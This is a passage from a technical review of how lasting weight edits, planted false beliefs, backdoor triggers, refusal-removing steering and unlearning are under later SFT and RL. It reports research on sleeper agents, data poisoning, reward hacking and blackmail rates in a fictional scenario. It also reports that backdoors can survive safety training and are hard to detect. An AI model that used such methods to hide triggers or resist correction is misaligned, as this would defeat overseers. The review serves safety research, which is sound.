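This seems likely, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because all the edited facts were false and all the pretrained facts were true. A model trained on text about Windows has many other associations that favour "Microsoft" and almost none that favour "Apple", and these may weaken the edit whenever the weights change. The selection of facts also made the edits harder to retain, because each one had to replace something the model had already learned well. Edits that correct outdated or partly learned facts might last better. Falsity probably doesn't fully explain the losses,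 since many of the zsRE edits of Cheng and colleagues disappeared too. A better control would edit in true facts that the model had not learned, and compare their retention with that of pretrained facts of equal confidence.

### ROME does best when the new data look like the edit

ROME's edits lasted longest, relative to the other methods, in the run where the model learned 3,000 new CounterFact statements. Single-layer fine-tuning and MALMEN both did badly in that run. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a fact to the format of a CounterFact prompt, a short statement that stops just before the answer. Training on web text or film reviews changes how the model processes such prompts, whereas training on more such statements preserves that processing.

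ROME's correction works only if the subject's name keeps producing roughly the same key k. Training a model to complete short factual statements puts some pressure on its early layers to keep producing useful keys for names in such statements, while training it to classify reviews puts much less.

One problem with this explanation is that the other two methods wrote their edits from the same statements in the same format but did not benefit from the match. This may be because both build their edits from gradients. Later training on similar statements with different answers produces similar gradients, so the new updates may change the weights in the same directions and overwrite the edit. The C⁻¹ term in ROME could protect its edits from some of this interference. Nobody has tested that account here. It would help to rewrite the same 3,000 facts as ordinary prose, so that only the format changed.

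The length of training is a weaker explanation. This run may well have changed the weights less, because the statements filled only about 12 batches per pass and the learning rate was lower than for web text. But a smaller change should have helped all the methods, and only ROME did better.

### Freezing the layers around an edit

The obvious way to protect an edit made in a single layer is to freeze that layer during later fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang tested this in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, on edits made by ROME and by single-layer fine-tuning.

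In one experiment, the researchers edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers after layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. More edits survived when training started at a higher layer, and when only the layers after 40 were trained, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. In another experiment, they edited layer 10 and trained a window of five layers. Retention of the edits was lowest when the window was centred on layer 10 and higher elsewhere, especially far from that layer. The pretrained facts scored about the same whichever layers were trained, which fits the idea that they are spread over many layers.

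The experiment with layer 1 also helps explain how edits fail. When training changes only layers after 10, the edited matrix and every key that reaches it stay the same, so the layer still returns v\* for the subject. If an edit fails in such a run, it is still stored, but later layers use the edited value differently. Training fewer of those layers limits how much that use can change.

Cheng and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. They edited layers 4 to 8 of Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned all layers, only the edited layers, or only the unedited layers with DoRA. They report that both kinds of selective training destroyed many more edits than training all layers. With 100 edits, edit success was 98.00% after training all layers and 72.00% after training only the unedited ones. With 1,000 edits, the figures were 90.55% and 60.30%.

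But the all-layer figures are not Llama 2's. They match the ones that Cheng and colleagues give elsewhere for GPT2-XL, to two decimals, on the original prompts, the reworded prompts and the related facts. The scores listed for the original model are GPT2-XL's as well. The selective-training figures probably do belong to Llama 2, because their scores on related facts, between 80% and 84%, are typical of that model and too high for GPT2-XL. With Llama 2's own results in place, the comparison looks like this (edit success in %, with success on reworded prompts in brackets):

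| Layers trained | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 (77.50) | 99.10 (67.80) |
| All | 61.00 (49.50) | 56.90 (42.85) |
| Edited layers only | 66.00 (68.00) | 57.80 (60.95) |
| Unedited layers only | 72.00 (64.00) | 60.30 (54.40) |

Freezing the edited layers now helps a little. On the original prompts, the gain is 11 points with 100 edits and about 3 with 1,000, which is barely larger than the sampling error. On reworded prompts, it is 12 to 15 points. The other main result also disappears, because training only the edited layers no longer removes more edits than training all layers. Cheng and colleagues write in the abstract that tuning unedited layers impairs more edits than full fine-tuning, but in the introduction that it helps preserve them.

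Their smaller test on GPT-J does not have the mix-up. After 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE, edit success was 99% before fine-tuning, 90% after fine-tuning all layers, 86% after fine-tuning only the unedited layers and 96% after fine-tuning only the edited ones. The last figure is high partly because that model learned much less from fine-tuning. It averaged 41% on the commonsense tasks, against 67% and 66% for the other two fine-tuned models. These averages are recalculated from the individual task scores because the published averages repeat Llama 2's. With 100 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, GPT-J scored 100% in every condition, so that test cannot show a difference between the conditions.

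What remains of the conflict is a difference in size. Freezing made edits in GPT2-XL last as well as pretrained facts, but in Llama 2 success still fell by 39 points with 1,000 edits, even though the training never touched the edited layers. The experiments differ in several ways that could account for this:

- Wen and Zhang put one fact into one layer of GPT2-XL. Cheng and colleagues put 100 or 1,000 facts into five layers of Llama 2, a larger model.
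- The editing methods were ROME and single-layer fine-tuning in one study and AlphaEdit in the other. AlphaEdit may be especially sensitive to shifts in the keys.
- Wen and Zhang's best result came from training eight layers. Cheng and colleagues trained every layer except the five edited ones, including those before layer 4.

The last difference probably matters a good deal, because training the layers before an edit can shift the edit's keys even when the edited matrix is frozen. Wen and Zhang's experiment with layer 1 rules out such a shift, but the Llama 2 experiment does not. Running the fine-tuned Llama 2 with its DoRA additions switched off below layer 4 would show how many of the lost edits come back.

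### What it costs to protect an edit

To keep an edit, it therefore makes more sense to freeze every layer up to and including the last edited one than to freeze only the edited layers. For MEMIT's usual edits in GPT-J, this would still allow every layer after layer 8 to train. Neither study tested this approach with thousands of edits, and later layers could still override some of them.

Freezing also makes the model harder to train. Wen and Zhang needed more passes through the data to reach the same stopping point when fewer layers could change, and they warn that if a model had enough edits spread over its layers, freezing the edited layers would leave nothing to train. In Llama 2 with 1,000 edits, freezing just the five edited layers lowered the average task score from about 80% to 72%, while raising edit success on the original prompts by only 3 points.

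Freezing layers also protects edits only if whoever fine-tunes the model later knows which layers to freeze. Training only the edited layers is little help to someone who wants to remove a malicious edit. In Llama 2 it removed no more edits than ordinary fine-tuning, and in GPT-J nearly all the edits still worked afterward.

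## False facts and hidden triggers planted by training

Wen and Zhang suggest that edits are fragile because they store a fact in one place and rely on one wording. If so, a fact learned from many different texts should last longer. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) plants facts this way. One language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, and the target model trains on them as if they were more pretraining text.

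### One false claim in 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe Anthropic's version of the method. They start with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, such as one where bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake instead of 350°F. A language model then lists the types of document that might mention each key point, plans specific documents of each type, and writes and revises them. In most experiments, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents.

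The researchers tested twelve false claims, ranging from invented news events to contradictions of basic science. The trained models generally gave the false version in multiple-choice and open questions. In the hardest test, the models saw the true and false descriptions together and had to choose the more likely one. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve a physics problem, but chose the true law in this comparison, so the training documents had not removed it.

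In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with a persuasive system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation). They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, usually one at a time. For SDF, they used 40,000 documents and as many ordinary web pages. AlphaEdit works on single-sentence facts, so they split each universe context into sentences and applied AlphaEdit to each one.

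Some tests involved the claim only indirectly. For example, the researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. SDF and prompting produced answers that fitted the false claims, while AlphaEdit mostly did not. The researchers then told the models that their recent training contained a falsehood, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often dropped the false claims, but the SDF models maintained all but the most implausible ones.

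AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage here because it was designed to replace one answer about one subject, not to install a whole story. Neither study trained the models further, so we don't know whether a claim that affects many answers would last. Wang and colleagues list this lack of further training as a limitation. They suggest a stricter test in which the model is trained to tell planted claims from true ones, to see whether it still fails.

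### Planted beliefs after instruction tuning

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained the base model Qwen3-14B on a mixture of web text and synthetic documents about an AI model with a particular concern for animal welfare. The documents also mention companies and other things that don't exist. The researchers then instruction-tuned the model on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. A control model had the same training, but with more web text in place of the synthetic documents.

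Afterwards the model gave a probability of about 94% that the invented things in the documents were real, compared with 53% for the control. Its belief in other made-up names rose by only 5 points, so the training had not just made it more likely to accept any invented name. SDF on a finished chat model often does have that side effect. Instruction tuning destroyed most of Wen and Zhang's ROME edits in Llama 3, but the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and it is easier to say whether a company exists than to give a particular fact about it. Still, this result is the best evidence that a planted belief can survive the step from base model to assistant.

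The behaviour was weaker than the belief. On a 100-point scale for how strongly a model expressed the concern for animals, the model trained on the documents before instruction tuning scored 46, and the control scored 29. When the researchers trained the control on the documents after instruction tuning, it scored 66. Instruction tuning may have weakened the behaviour, or SDF may simply have a stronger effect on a finished chat model. The later training was also small by commercial standards and included no reinforcement learning.

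### Does later training disable the change or push against it?

The main proposal of Nutter and colleagues is a shortcut called grafting, which also helps explain how planted changes fail. They train the base model on the documents, record the weight change Δ, and add Δ to the finished chat model. Let B be the base model's weights and U(B) the change that post-training (all the training that turns a base model into an assistant) makes to them. The two procedures give

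documents first: B + Δ + U(B + Δ)

grafting: B + Δ + U(B)

If Δ has no effect after grafting, ordinary post-training has changed the rest of the model too much for Δ to work. If Δ works after grafting but not when it is added before post-training, the cause must be whatever post-training did differently because Δ was already there, which is the difference between U(B + Δ) and U(B).

Grafted changes mostly worked. With five false facts in Qwen3-14B, the grafted model scored 82 out of 100 for belief, compared with 93 for SDF on the chat model and 10 for the untouched model. OLMo-3-32B's developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training, and a single Δ from before instruction tuning worked after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The behaviour was usually weaker than with SDF on the chat model. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to disable a planted change just by changing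 the other weights. This may not hold for changes learned from conversations. When the researchers grafted a change learned from bad medical advice, it had almost no effect until they roughly tripled its strength.

A test on a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave a different result for the normal order. Another team had trained the model on documents about a constitution, a written set of principles for how an AI should behave. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each version used blackmail in a fictional scenario.

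| Stage | Control | Documents first | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 19 | 0 | – |
| After SFT | 37 | 31.5 | 1.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 32.5 | 0.2 |

SFT removed most of the benefit. With 400 samples per model, the remaining gap of 5.5 points could be chance, but the gap of 12.5 points after reinforcement learning is too large to be chance. The change still worked when grafted into the post-trained weights, so post-training must have counteracted it when it was present from the start. One plausible reason is that training corrects the model's mistakes on the new examples, and a model with different tendencies makes different mistakes, so it gets different corrections. Nutter and colleagues did not train the grafted models further, and more SFT might have eroded those models' good behaviour too.

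### A belief that did not steer reinforcement learning

A planted belief can also shape what a model learns from later fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended behaviour, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and found that the models learned different values.

Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes learn to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. This can make them behave badly in unrelated situations too. A system prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable during training can prevent this wider misbehavior. To test whether a belief planted in advance would do the same, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for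 developers to find flaws.

The model appeared to accept this, since it defended the idea in debates and approved of examples of its own hacking. But after reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, it behaved worse than models without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. The system prompt did prevent the problem.

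In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Reward hacking doesn't normally change how the model reasons about ethics, but after training on these documents and the same kind of reinforcement learning, the model favoured consequences more. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but does not easily override one the model already has. They also suggest that their first set of documents strengthened the model's link between hacking and misbehaviour, which would explain why the models trained on them behaved worse.

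The experiment shows that a belief can pass the main belief tests and still fail to guide later learning. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning erased the belief, since those tests examined the model before reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from one model and a short training run of 24 steps.

### Tendencies from pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, planted tendencies from the start of training. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of them on text that was about 1% synthetic. One model's synthetic text described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving badly. All the models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 pairs of answers.

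Before post-training, the model trained on the good examples chose the harmful option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary text. After post-training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 9% and 34%. The increase from the bad examples did not last. The model trained on them chose the harmful option in 51% of scenarios before post-training, but less often than the ordinary-text model afterwards.

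This asymmetry is probably due partly to the roughly 176,000 safety examples in the post-training data, which reinforced the effect of the good documents and counteracted that of the bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest another reason, that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a follow-up on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained versions of it on 230,000 of the same good or bad documents, then on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On the original test questions, the model trained on good documents still did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the two mostly behaved alike. Post-training may have erased the difference there, or the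 documents may never have affected such tasks.

### False biology documents that taught no false biology

SDF also looks like a way to suppress dangerous knowledge. Wang and colleagues taught Claude 3.5 Haiku false information about four dangerous topics. When they got past its refusals, it almost always gave the false information.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried something similar on a larger scale and failed. They were pretraining models on data without hazardous biology, and hoped that adding false biology would make the knowledge even harder to restore. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 biology documents in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert was not meant to notice, and the other was radically altered and full of references to school-level cell biology. They mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of pretraining.

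Models trained on the false documents seemed slightly slower to learn the real biology in later fine-tuning, but there was no convincing improvement over leaving the hazardous text out. Training on the false documents also often raised the models' scores on questions about hazardous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological terms to guess better on multiple-choice questions. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, when chance is 25%. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately did not produce a coherent set of false beliefs. This fits the difference in method well, since Wang and colleagues used 40,000 documents to support one consistent story, while each of O'Brien and colleagues' documents could contain its own errors, and some may have contradicted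 each other. The models also knew little hazardous biology to begin with, so there was little for the false documents to suppress.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known case of planted behaviour surviving safety training. The researchers trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. They then applied SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they provoked bad behaviour and trained against it. The triggered behaviour survived, most strongly in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the real cue more precisely.

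*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that a trigger planted by editing a model's weights directly, rather than by training on many examples, also kept working after later fine-tuning.

An obvious explanation is that the later data never contain the trigger. If the model already behaves well on every safety example, those examples provide no training signal to change its behavior when the trigger appears. This explanation also fits how weight updates work, because training on inputs whose keys have little in common with the trigger's key barely changes a layer's output for the trigger.

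This can't be the whole explanation. Wen and Zhang removed training texts that shared content words with their edited facts, but most of the ROME edits in Llama 3 still disappeared. In *Sleeper Agents*, neither the small nor the large models saw the cue during safety training, yet the behaviour lasted better in the large ones.

Later work also gives mixed support. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) found that safety fine-tuning removed behaviour tied to a broad condition more easily than behaviour tied to a simple cue, although the difference was smaller in the larger model. This fits the overlap explanation, since a broad condition is more likely to overlap with later data. But *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that three of four planted behaviours measurably survived SFT and DPO, including a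 change in the model's stated beliefs that needed no trigger. The fourth, which did not measurably survive, used a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

A behaviour is probably more likely to last if its trigger is missing from later training data, but a missing trigger is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to last. How directly the later training opposes the behaviour also seems to matter. Researchers who know the trigger could separate these two effects by adding it to the later data with harmless answers. If the behaviour then disappeared quickly, it had lasted mainly because nothing had trained against it.

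### Inheriting someone else's changes

A company that builds on a published base model therefore can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove false facts or hidden triggers. Fine-tuning may well destroy a false fact that someone edited in. It destroyed most AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, but most of the edits in GPT-J survived. Facts planted through documents may be harder to remove, and a hidden trigger is harder still to check for, because the company doesn't know what to test.

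Examining a model's activations can reveal some planted falsehoods, but not all. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a simple classifier to tell true from false statements by the model's activations, testing it each time on a topic left out of its training. It detected most of the planted falsehoods but missed all the false events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five from before, which were the most plausible ones. The classifier was also trained on labelled examples of other facts planted in the same model, which a company that downloads a model would not normally have.

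## Steering built into the weights, followed by SFT or RLHF

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour and weights separately, because a model's answers can't show whether fine-tuning erased an edit or routed around it. Their edits changed habits, such as answer length, not facts.

### Writing a direction into the weights

Activation steering relies on the finding that many concepts and habits correspond roughly to a direction in a model's activations. To find the direction for brevity, Glass and colleagues ran prompts that invite long answers through the model with and without an instruction to be very brief. They averaged the activations in each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get the direction d.

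Researchers often steer a model by changing its activations while it runs. To make the change permanent, one can edit each matrix W that writes to the running vector passed from layer to layer:

W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

Multiplying both sides by dᵀ shows what this does. Since dᵀd = 1,

dᵀW′ = (1 + a)dᵀW

Each entry in the row dᵀW is how strongly one input makes the matrix write along d. With a = 0.5, the edited matrix writes 50% more strongly along d, and its output at right angles to d stays the same. Changing the plus sign to a minus weakens the habit, and a = 1 then removes d from the matrix's output.

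For the brevity edit, the researchers searched for a separate strength in each layer that would shorten answers while changing the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as little as possible. In early tests, a strength of 1 in every layer had produced degenerate text. Their other edit weakened the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests.

They made both edits in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained all the weights with either SFT or RLHF. The SFT runs used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a large instruction-tuning collection, and made 1,024 weight updates. The RLHF runs used prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset and made about 420 updates with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Neither dataset was meant to undo the edits, and little in either discouraged short answers. However, roughly 0.1% of OpenOrca's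 answers are refusals, and the reward model in the RLHF runs gave harmful answers low scores.

### How much of the behaviour lasts

The brevity test was the average length of a model's answers to 300 questions, each with an instruction to be brief. Behavioural preservation compares the average length L at three points:

P = (L_original − L_fine-tuned) / (L_original − L_edited)

A score of 1 means that the full effect remains, and 0 means that answers are back to their original length. A score above 1 means that answers are even shorter than they were right after the edit. The table gives the average lengths in tokens.

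| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF | RLHF without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 131.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 121.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | 111.6 |

For Llama-3.1-8B after RLHF,

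P = (169.8 − 77.4) / (169.8 − 85.1) = 92.4 / 84.7 = 1.09

This looks like more than full preservation because RLHF also shortened the answers of an unedited copy, to 131.3 tokens (last column). The 256-token cap on answers during training may be why. After RLHF, the edited model's answers were 53.9 tokens shorter than that copy's, compared with 84.7 tokens before, so about 64% of the edit's effect survived. Across all five models, the average difference fell from 47.1 to 36.5 tokens. The brevity edit clearly outlasted RLHF, though probably not as completely as the reported average preservation of 103% suggests.

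After SFT, brevity steering kept 73% of its effect on average, but no single model was close to that average. The three Llama models kept all of the effect or more, Qwen3-14B kept 29%, and SOLAR went back to its original answer length. The paper doesn't report how long unedited models' answers were after SFT, so it's unclear how much of this was due to SFT changing answer length in general.

The refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under SFT and only 2% under RLHF. Here, unedited models provide a control for SFT. Their average refusal rate barely changed (90% before SFT, 94% after), so SFT didn't just make every model refuse much more. SOLAR is a partial exception. After SFT, its edited copy returned to the original refusal rate of about 60%, but its unedited copy rose to 79%, so some of the edit's effect probably remained.

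Glass and colleagues attribute the loss to the refusals in OpenOrca. If they are right, about 260 examples were enough to restore most of a habit the models had learned earlier. They did not test this by varying the number of refusals in the SFT data.

### The edit is still in the weights

The vector recovery ratio applies the same idea to the weights. Let s be the length of dᵀW, which is how strongly the matrix writes along d overall. Then

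ρ = (s_fine-tuned − s_edited) / (s_original − s_edited)

Suppose an edit raises s from 10 to 15 and fine-tuning lowers it to 14.9. Then ρ = (14.9 − 15)/(10 − 15) = 0.02, so fine-tuning has undone 2% of the edit. Over all 20 runs (five models, two edits, two kinds of training), ρ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. It averaged only 0.01 even in the SFT runs where the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect.

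Because ρ compares lengths, it can't tell whether the original pattern in dᵀW has come back or a different one has appeared. The researchers therefore also measured how far the weight change from fine-tuning, U, cancelled the weight change from the edit, E:

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖E‖² is the sum of E's squared entries. If fine-tuning exactly undid the edit, U would be −E and the reversal would be 100%. The largest reversal in any run was 0.79%, and the average was 0.09%.

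The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning changed the matrices in a direction nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to the one that would restore them. In the six runs where the edit had removed d completely, the average directional similarity (cosine) between dᵀU and the original dᵀW was 0.071. Across all the runs, fine-tuning changed the matrices about 2.9 times as much along d as along a random direction, but the matrices began to write along d in response to different inputs than before.

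The small size of the update probably matters more than its direction. When an edit removes d completely, the reversal equals the size of the update along d, relative to the original dᵀW, multiplied by the cosine. In the SFT runs with the refusal edit, that relative size averaged about 2%, so even a perfectly aligned update would have undone only about 2% of the removal. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to move the weights far enough to reverse an edit this large. The same calculation would be easy to run on ROME or MEMIT edits, since it needs only the weights before the edit, after the edit and after fine-tuning.

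Glass and colleagues also found no significant correlation between recovery in the weights and recovery in behaviour (r = 0.23, n = 20, p = 0.32). This is weaker evidence than the small size of the reversals, because a moderate correlation could easily go undetected in 20 runs, ρ barely varied, and the sample mixes two behaviours with different scales. The run with the largest reversal also had the most behavioural recovery. Still, undoing 0.79% of an edit seems unlikely to restore an entire behaviour.

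### What took over from the edit?

These measurements are strong evidence against erasure and leave rerouting as the likely explanation, but the researchers did not trace the new route. Other parts of the model may now produce the habit without using d. The researchers measured only the matrices they had edited, so they would have missed a change in, for example, the matrices that determine which tokens the model attends to. Or the edited matrices may produce the habit by writing along d for different inputs, which would fit the unusually large update in that direction.

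Glass and colleagues expect that d no longer controls the recovered behaviour. Repeating the edit after fine-tuning would test this. If the behaviour disappeared again, it would still depend on d.

The results also don't show that RLHF is less damaging than SFT, because the two used different data, and SFT had a learning rate ten times as high and more than twice as many updates. The paper warns against attributing the difference to the training method, although its abstract says that degradation depends on the training algorithm as well as the data.

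The percentages also can't be applied to facts edited into base models. All five models had already been through instruction tuning, and the refusal edit suppressed a habit they had learned well, which SFT could restore from whatever parts of it remained. Edited facts often fail differently, as in Wen and Zhang's Windows Mobile example, where the original answer did not return. However, Wen and Zhang's experiments with frozen layers suggest that edited facts, like the refusal edit, can stop working while remaining in the weights. DPO similarly seems to leave in place the components that promote toxic text.

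### Does reinforcement learning forget less than SFT?

RLHF might preserve an edit better than SFT because reinforcement learning usually trains a model on answers it has just produced itself (on-policy training). If a model has been edited to refuse less often, it rarely produces a refusal that could be rewarded. SFT trains the model on refusals whether or not it would have produced them.

Several studies have compared how much SFT and reinforcement learning damage abilities a model already has. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. At the same score on the new task, the models trained with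 GRPO had lost much less of their earlier ability than those trained with SFT.

They found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had shifted, as measured by the KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The divergence is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and grows as they become more different. In a small image-classification experiment, the trained model's divergence from the original explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

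A made-up example shows why on-policy training should cause a smaller shift. A question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and a wrong answer 10%. Training it only on the correct answers it produces leads to 67% A and 33% B. The divergence of this new distribution from the old one is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. If the SFT examples always give B, the model ends up at 100% B, with a divergence of log(1/0.3), or about 1.20. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the second has moved much further from the original.

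This also implies that SFT can cause little forgetting if its examples are close to what the model would have written. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in the image experiment. They calculated which fully correct set of answers diverged least from the original model. SFT on those answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result for language models. After SFT on answers written by a Qwen model, another Qwen model forgot less than a Gemma model did.

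Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found an even larger gap between the methods. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, SFT raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. The researchers attribute the difference to on-policy data, because a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm also caused little forgetting, as did SFT when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

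### The gap shrinks when SFT is tuned to avoid forgetting

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) published the main reply, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They repeated the MMLU experiment, changing only the SFT learning rate and batch size. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | Average of other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, learning rate 0.00005, batches of 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
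| SFT, learning rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| GRPO | +12.0 | −1.2 |

With the gentler settings, SFT taught the model as much as GRPO did and caused no forgetting on average. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, training on answers from the original model, but the model learned less. Joshi and colleagues' results show that reducing forgetting doesn't have to mean learning less, and that a single badly chosen learning rate can make SFT seem to cause far more forgetting than it has to.

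Reinforcement learning kept some advantage in smaller models. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the gentler SFT lowered performance on other tasks by 2.7 points after training on MMLU and by 3.9 after training on instruction following, while GRPO lowered it by 0.1 and 0.3. The criticism also applies less to *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best results from many settings.

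Much of this forgetting may be a reduced ability to produce answers in the right form, with the facts themselves retained. In one run by Joshi and colleagues, harsh SFT on tool use lowered Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score from 73.3% to 40.1%, but its MMLU score only from 71.8% to 70.5%. In general, scores fell far more on tasks that required a written answer than on tasks with fixed answer options. This explanation fits Wen and Zhang's finding that later training hardly affected pretrained facts.

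### Reinforcement learning can forget too

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a vision-language model on five recent tasks, one after another. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 59.3% when each task was tested right after the model learned it to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%, a drop about twice as large.

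Forgetting can even occur within a single task. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out that a question gives GRPO no training signal when all the sampled answers are correct, since none is better than average. Training then concentrates on other questions, and the model can lose solutions it had already found. To isolate this effect, they collected the successful answers from GRPO runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding problems, final success rates averaged 12.4 points below each problem's best with the original order and 4.3 points below with the shuffled order. Mixing earlier successes back into training reduced forgetting.

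The link between KL divergence and forgetting is also less regular than *RL's Razor* suggests. Chen and colleagues did not always find it in their experiments. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each comparison had only six data points. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues report that a model trained with reinforcement learning diverged more from the original than an SFT model did, yet forgot less. However, they measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, and their reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so their result does not directly test the claim in *RL's Razor*.

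None of these comparisons involved edited facts. They make it plausible that on-policy training would disturb an edit less than SFT with a high learning rate, but the advantage over carefully tuned SFT could be small. Reinforcement learning might also fail to protect an edit that never comes up in its prompts, because nothing would reward the edited answer. A direct test would train one copy of an edited model on-policy and another with SFT on the same task, tune each method for retention, and count the surviving edits once both copies had reached the same score.

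## Unlearned facts that return when the model is retrained on other facts

Glass and colleagues could look for their edit in the weights because they had put it there. Researchers can't check for an unlearned fact as easily, since nobody knows exactly which weights store a fact from pretraining. Fine-tuning the model on the unlearned facts doesn't show whether it still had them, because it could be learning them again. Counting the training steps until the facts return doesn't help much either, because no particular number of steps separates remembering from learning.

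Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, got around this by retraining the model on different facts from the ones they tested. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of facts that the model knows and that give no clues to one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of them.
4. Ask the model about the remaining fifth.

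Suppose the unlearned facts include the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and the year Pac-Man came out (1980). Retraining the model on the first date can't teach it the second. If the model can date Pac-Man again afterwards, the date must still have been in its weights, and unlearning had only masked it. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes the retraining as a way to make the model "try" to answer. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to fail on such questions, retraining on some of them should weaken that tendency for all of them.

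A high score shows that the knowledge is still in the model, but a low score doesn't prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would not bring back the others.

### What counts as removing a fact

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would happen if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949, and a model trained on that world's text. If unlearning removes the year completely, the weights should come out the same in both worlds, apart from the randomness of training. Write Y for the right answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

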